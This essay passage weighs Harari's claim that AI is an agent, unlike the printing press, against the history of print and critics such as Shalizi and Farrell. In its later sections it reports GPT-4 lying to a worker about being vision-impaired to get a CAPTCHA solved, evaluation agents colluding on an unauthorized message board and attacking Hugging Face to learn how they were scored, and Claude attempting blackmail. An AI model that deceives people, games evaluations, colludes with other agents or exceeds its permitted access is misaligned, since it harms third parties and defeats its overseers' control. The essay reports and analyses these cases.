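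However, Poole's point weakens Harari's parallel between science and witch-hunting. Witch trials were older than the press and could evidently go on without it, though perhaps not so widely. If cumulative science could not go on without print, then print mattered more to science than to the witch hunts, and "accelerated" is too weak a word for its effect on science. Harari's claim to Isaacson that the link with science is a myth is even harder to defend.

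Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection AI, draws an optimistic lesson from the same history. In Armchair Expert's *Reid Hoffman Returns*, a podcast episode about his book *Superagency*, he argued that neither science nor the middle class would have been possible without the printing press. Poole makes the same argument about science, and Harari can accept it. The claim about the middle class needs a narrower definition of the term than Hoffman gives, because merchants and bankers were running Florence before Gutenberg printed anything. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that the press would have brought these benefits however people used it. Hoffman himself says that a healthier society depends on building networks of trust, which is close to Harari's view of institutions.

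### Who made printed books reliable

This argument reflects an older dispute between historians about whether the press itself made knowledge more reliable. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that it did. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text, especially in complicated tables and diagrams. A printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies, so scholars in different countries could discuss the same page, find the same mistake and have it corrected in the next edition. She called this property typographical fixity. One of her examples is the young Tycho Brahe, who could compare tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus and see that neither matched his observations.

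Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that presses had no such built-in reliability. Early printers made errors and pirated one another's work, and readers often had to judge whether a book was what it appeared to be. People had to make print trustworthy through the rules of the trade, the reputations of particular printers and, later, bodies such as the Royal Society. Johns also cites Tycho, who had his own press and paper mill on his island and gave away most of his books as gifts. For Johns, an astronomer who spent so much to control his printing is poor evidence that print was inherently reliable.

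The preface to Copernicus's book fits both accounts, because print spread both the misleading text and its correction, while astronomers identified its author through personal contacts. Andreas Osiander, the theologian who saw the book through the press, added the preface unsigned and used it to tell readers not to take the theory as true. It was printed in every copy, and readers could easily mistake it for Copernicus's own opinion. Astronomers worked out who had written it and passed the information on. Maestlin wrote Osiander's name in his copy, and an earlier owner of Kepler's copy had done the same. Kepler then exposed Osiander in print in 1609, 66 years after the book was published.

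Johns's account is closer to Harari's, and Eisenstein's is closer to Poole's. But if Eisenstein is even partly right, the press helped scholars find and correct errors, and Harari cannot credit the gains in knowledge to institutions alone. Much of the weak form of the view he rejects, that more information tends to help over time, would then remain unrefuted.

Palmer's account partly explains the delay before science. She describes print as a single revolution that kept producing new effects for about 150 years, much as computers led to the internet, mobile phones and social media. Printers could not distribute hundreds of copies of a book until they could use Venetian shipping and, later, book fairs, and she says they were not making money until the 1490s. Pamphlets became important in the 1510s, and newspapers came later. Europe therefore had the press in 1450 but was not yet flooded with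 print, and some of Harari's 200 years were spent building the trade.

She also thinks publishers developed some of the remedies themselves. Readers could not tell whether a pamphlet about a murderous doctor was true, but a newspaper had a reputation to protect because it had to keep its subscribers from week to week. In eighteenth-century London, *The Gentleman's Magazine* compared newspaper reports that contradicted one another and tried to judge which was right. Harari counts newspapers among his truth-seeking institutions, so he can accept most of this. But these businesses made money by being more reliable than their rivals, and his picture of publishers chasing engagement hardly accounts for them.

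## AI as an agent and what print can still teach about it

People did all the selecting in the history of print. Printers chose to reissue the *Malleus*, astronomers chose to annotate Copernicus, and censors in Rome chose which passages to strike out. Harari argues that AI changes this. He makes the argument in the sixth chapter of *Nexus*, "The New Members: How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses", and summarized it for Gardels. The inventor of a printing press decides what to print, and the inventor of an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, but an AI starts to make such decisions itself. Harari therefore calls every earlier technology a tool, because a person always decides how to use it, and calls AI an agent, because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself.

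### Deciding and inventing

Harari's most useful example is a coffee machine, which he describes to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin in a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*. A machine that makes an espresso when Sorkin presses a button is not AI, because it only does what its makers programmed. It would be AI if it had watched him for weeks, predicted that he would like an espresso and made one unasked. It would be AI beyond doubt if it had also invented a new drink, which Harari calls Bespresso, and served it to him.

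A system can make decisions without being able to create new ideas, and vice versa. A credit-scoring program can decide who gets a loan without having a new idea, and a chatbot can draft a story for an author who then decides whether to publish it. In conversation with Gardels, Harari contrasts AI with the press mainly on the grounds that AI can make decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he relies on new ideas instead. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible, he argues, but it could not write new commentaries on it or compose a new holy book.

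Neither ability requires consciousness, and Harari does not claim that AI has it. In his definition, it is mainly learning that separates an agent from an automatic device. A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the moment, but it cannot learn, and its maker fixed in advance what would set it off. Harari's definition of a tool depends on how people use a thing as well as on what it is. An AI model is close to a tool when a person reads each answer before acting on it, but the same model is closer to an agent when people leave it to run on its own.

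### Who decided what in Myanmar

Harari's main historical case of an AI making decisions is the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, in 2016 and 2017. The attackers murdered thousands of people and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. Harari says the propaganda behind the violence spread largely on Facebook. Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reproduces a passage of *Nexus* in which he contrasts Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered Muslims and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. He writes that "the algorithms were the kingmakers" in the contest for attention between such people. He argues that they could have promoted cookery lessons or Buddhist teaching on kindness, but they "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

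Users wrote the posts, and people also called for violence outside Facebook. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, Erin Kissane lists speeches by military officers and party politicians, Buddhist temples, YouTube videos and anonymous messages sent by Bluetooth in cafés. She thinks Facebook mattered more than the rest because it was on every phone.

Facebook, now Meta, made several of the most important decisions. It set its algorithms to increase user engagement because its income depended on how long people stayed. According to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, the company also responded weakly to earlier violence in 2012, ran payment schemes that rewarded inflammatory material, and let a large covert influence operation flourish although it knew of similar ones elsewhere. Harari notes in *Nexus* that Facebook hired just one Burmese speaker for millions of users.

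That left the algorithm to choose which posts to show each user and which groups to recommend. A ranking algorithm predicts from past behaviour which posts will hold a person's attention, and puts those at the top. Nobody at Facebook picked the posts about the Rohingya, and Harari says most of the staff knew nothing about Myanmar. The algorithm made decisions in his sense, since its choices depended on what it had learned and no person had specified them. But he also told Sorkin that the algorithms spread hatred "deliberately", which is an overstatement, because an algorithm that ranks by engagement would have promoted cooking lessons if they had kept people on the site equally well. Some of the engagement may also have been fake, because covert operations of the kind Kissane describes use fake likes and comments.

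Harari wants the law to hold companies liable for what their algorithms promote, but not for what their users write. He compares Facebook to a newspaper whose chief editor puts a conspiracy theory on the front page and then protests that somebody else wrote it. His proposal is consistent with calling the algorithm an agent, since newspapers are responsible for their editors' decisions. But it doesn't depend on that claim, because a lawyer would also recommend holding a company liable for a dangerous product.

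The Myanmar case supports Harari's comparison of AI with print at least as well as it supports his contrast between them. In his account, the people who published the *Malleus* were also chasing engagement, so selection for profit could evidently do harm without a machine making the choices. But a printer could look at the book and refuse to print it, whereas nobody at Facebook looked at what the algorithm was spreading. The algorithm therefore mattered less as a new actor with its own purposes than as a replacement for people who might have objected. We also learn little from the case about AI creating new ideas because, as Harari says, people invented the stories and the algorithms only spread them.

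### New ideas

Poole wrote in his Guardian review that nobody had yet seen a chatbot create a new idea. Harari's evidence at that time was mixed. He told Sorkin about a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, needed a person to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep machines out of websites. When the worker it approached asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The lie suited the situation but wasn't very inventive. Harari's better example, which he repeated to El País in July 2026, is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world Go champion in 2016 with a new way of playing. But AlphaGo was not a chatbot, so it doesn't refute Poole's claim.

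On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI (November 2026), reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

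Because Alpöge steered much of the work, the Riemann proof is imperfect evidence that an AI can create ideas "by itself". A result from 2 December is better evidence. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. It asks whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space, other than the trivial cases, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and the company posted it as a five-page paper signed by Claude, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). Mathematicians had posed the question decades earlier, but the model had to construct an example that none of them had managed to find, and it is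 hard to see why that would not count as a new idea.

These results are enough to support Harari's claim that AI can create new ideas, but mathematics is an unusually safe field for them. A proof checker could verify 17 million lines that no person could read. In his Barnes & Noble essay, Harari worries about AI leading religious cults and causing financial crises. No proof checker can test a new scripture, and a new financial product may seem to work for years before it fails. The best evidence that AI can invent therefore comes from a field where people can detect false ideas quickly, and where Harari's pessimism about truth applies least.

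### Decisions nobody asked for

The evidence about AI's decisions has also improved since Myanmar. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, in the industry's sense of models that issue commands to other programs and act on the results. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

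OpenAI chose to test hacking skills, and its staff left the gap that allowed the agents to communicate. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to cooperate. Apparently about 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so their shared circumstances did not determine what each would do. A printing press can't do anything comparable, and neither could Facebook's algorithm, which only chose what to show or recommend to users, always by the same measure.

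The agents in this attack meet Harari's definition, which requires a system to make decisions by itself but doesn't specify where its goals come from. Their interest in their scores was clearly connected to the evaluation they were in, so the attack is much better evidence that AI can choose its own means than that it has goals independent of people.

### Storybooks or agents

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in the journal Science in 2025 that it is a mistake to think of large AI models mainly as intelligent agents. They classed the models with print, markets and bureaucracies as cultural and social technologies, which let people use what other people have learned. A market price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it.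 On this view, AI is the same kind of technology as the press, and Harari is wrong to treat it as fundamentally different.

The article came out before the events of 2026. That autumn, Shalizi and Farrell extended the view to agents in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026). They borrow from Albert Lord's study of illiterate Yugoslav singers, who did not memorise their long epics but recomposed them at each performance from stock characters, phrases and scenes. They argue that a language model compresses most of what people have written and recombines it in a similar way. An agent can also send commands to other programs and work the results into its story. In mathematics, it combines existing ideas and uses Lean to check the result. They cite the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who describes the OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question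 about the flow of fluids, as "wrappers" around people's accumulated mathematics.

Shalizi and Farrell explain the attack on Hugging Face as role play that went wrong. OpenAI had asked the agents to play hackers. One apparently stopped when it realised what it was taking part in, then rejoined after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it onto a different storyline. They give a similar account of an earlier case in which Claude tried to blackmail people. Anthropic traced that behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival.

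Shalizi and Farrell accept that agents solve open problems and break into computers, and they reject the idea that such models merely parrot their training text. So they agree with Harari that AI can take steps that no person chose. They also call the systems agents, even in their title, so their dispute with him is largely about what the word should imply. Harari uses it to mark a break with every earlier technology, while Shalizi and Farrell apply it to stored human knowledge that people have set to work.

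Their account of where the behaviour comes from does not rule out a decision. They say that Achilles, the hero of Homer's *Iliad*, inspired Alexander the Great, but Alexander still decided to invade Persia. They could reply that Alexander's ambition lasted for years, while one word on a message board changed what an agent was doing. That is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it by checking whether a model keeps the same goals across different settings.

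Shalizi and Farrell also disagree with Harari's claim, made to Gardels, that the "A" in "AI" should stand for "alien" because AI makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. They think AI is made entirely of human culture. The attack supports their view, since an agent that waits for authorisation and hurries to meet a deadline is behaving much as a person would. If they are right, people who want to prevent such behaviour should look closely at the stories in the training text.

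The comparison with markets and bureaucracies raises another problem for Harari. A market sets prices that nobody chose, so if it counts as a technology, not every earlier technology was a tool. Harari's answer in *Nexus* is that people were essential links in all the older networks, whereas computers can deal directly with one another, as the agents on the message board did. For many practical purposes, though, the label "agent" matters little. Neely (2026) points out in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* that once an organisation connects a system's outputs to money, decisions and permissions, the system holds power whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

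### What Harari has said since

Harari has kept his definition of AI as an agent and become more urgent about the consequences. The 2025 paperback of *Nexus* adds new material, including an afterword, but keeps the title of the sixth chapter. In January 2026 he spoke at Davos in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), where The Christian Post quotes him as comparing AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to prepare a salad or kill someone. The comparison leaves out AI's ability to create new ideas, but he included it again in July, when he told El País that an AI weapon could invent another weapon that nobody had known about.

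Harari's predicted dates have moved closer. In 2024 he told Gardels that the AIs of the day were "idiots" outside their narrow fields, and compared them to amoebas in a digital evolution that might produce its first dinosaurs by 2040 or 2050. According to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he told the editor of The Economist that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028, and agreed with Elon Musk that money would disappear within ten years. The evidence from mathematics and from the Hugging Face attack supports only the general direction of these forecasts.

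He has also put more weight on bureaucracy. Neely reports a talk in Milan, published on 30 October 2026, in which Harari answered people who say an AI dropped in a jungle could never build an army. He said that a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through a financial system, and that an AI can handle more documents than any banker. He had made much the same point to Gardels about lawyers, so only the emphasis has changed. The change brings him closer to Farrell and his colleagues, because it places AI's power in institutions that people built.

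At an event in London on 5 October 2026, Harari said that AI is not like the atom bomb or the printing press, and that people usually compare it with earlier technologies to play down its importance or danger (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). He has a point about how people use the comparison. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, a book historian's protest against that slogan, Drimmer (2025) complains that AI's promoters use it to promise a similar liberation. But Harari used print in *Nexus* to warn about AI, and he can't easily keep that warning if nothing like AI has ever existed.

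### Why the history of print should still matter

The best reply is that AI's agency makes the warning from print stronger. Printed works have no effect until somebody reads them, yet Europe still needed academies, journals and newspapers to sort them, so a technology that acts by itself must need such institutions more.

This argument depends on a premise about print that the history supports unevenly. The *Malleus* had a modest effect on the spread of witch trials, and astronomers were checking and correcting one another's work a century before the Royal Society. If print needed formal institutions less than Harari thinks, its history gives weaker support to his argument about AI.

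Even if the premise is true, the argument shows that AI needs more oversight, but not that it needs the same kind as print. Scholars could take their time over a book. The misleading preface to Copernicus's book stood for decades before Kepler exposed it in print, and astronomy survived the delay. The agent that rejoined the attack on Hugging Face had six minutes. Peer review works on claims that readers can examine later, and it is poorly suited to an action that ends before anyone sees it.

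An agent can also interfere with the institutions that are meant to check it. A press could not take part in the Royal Society's decisions, but Harari expects AIs to work inside banks, courts and universities. An institution that relies on AI to find errors might miss the ones the AI makes. But an AI, unlike a press, can refuse to help produce a manual for witch-hunters. Its developers can train it to do so, or to check other systems' work. So it does not follow in every respect that, because a press needed institutions, an agent needs them even more.

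Harari seems to see part of this. He told Sorkin that nobody can write rules in advance for the next fifty years of AI, and called for "living institutions" with the best people and technology that can spot problems as they develop and react at once. The proposal is sensible, but such institutions would be very different from a scientific academy, and the history of print gives little guidance on how to build them.

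That history is more useful if we compare AI with the people who used the press. Harari makes this comparison himself when he discusses editors with Sorkin. In the late fourth century, church councils at Hippo and Carthage decided which Christian texts belonged in the Bible. They admitted the First Epistle to Timothy, which told women to be silent, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman preaches and works miracles. The bishops had written neither text, but their selection shaped what Christians believed about women for centuries. Harari argues that algorithms now do the work of such editors, and that media companies have long experience of answering for what they promote.

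Inquisitors, printers and editors were all agents in Harari's sense, and there is plenty of evidence about how societies restrained them or failed to. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on how alien AI turns out to be, and Shalizi and Farrell's best case against Harari is on this point. It also depends on whether anyone can remove an AI that does harm. The bishop at Innsbruck could expel Kramer, though he could not stop him writing. Harari told Gardels that switching off AI would be far harder once billions of AIs were running hospitals, schools and armies, because nobody could shut all of those down at once.
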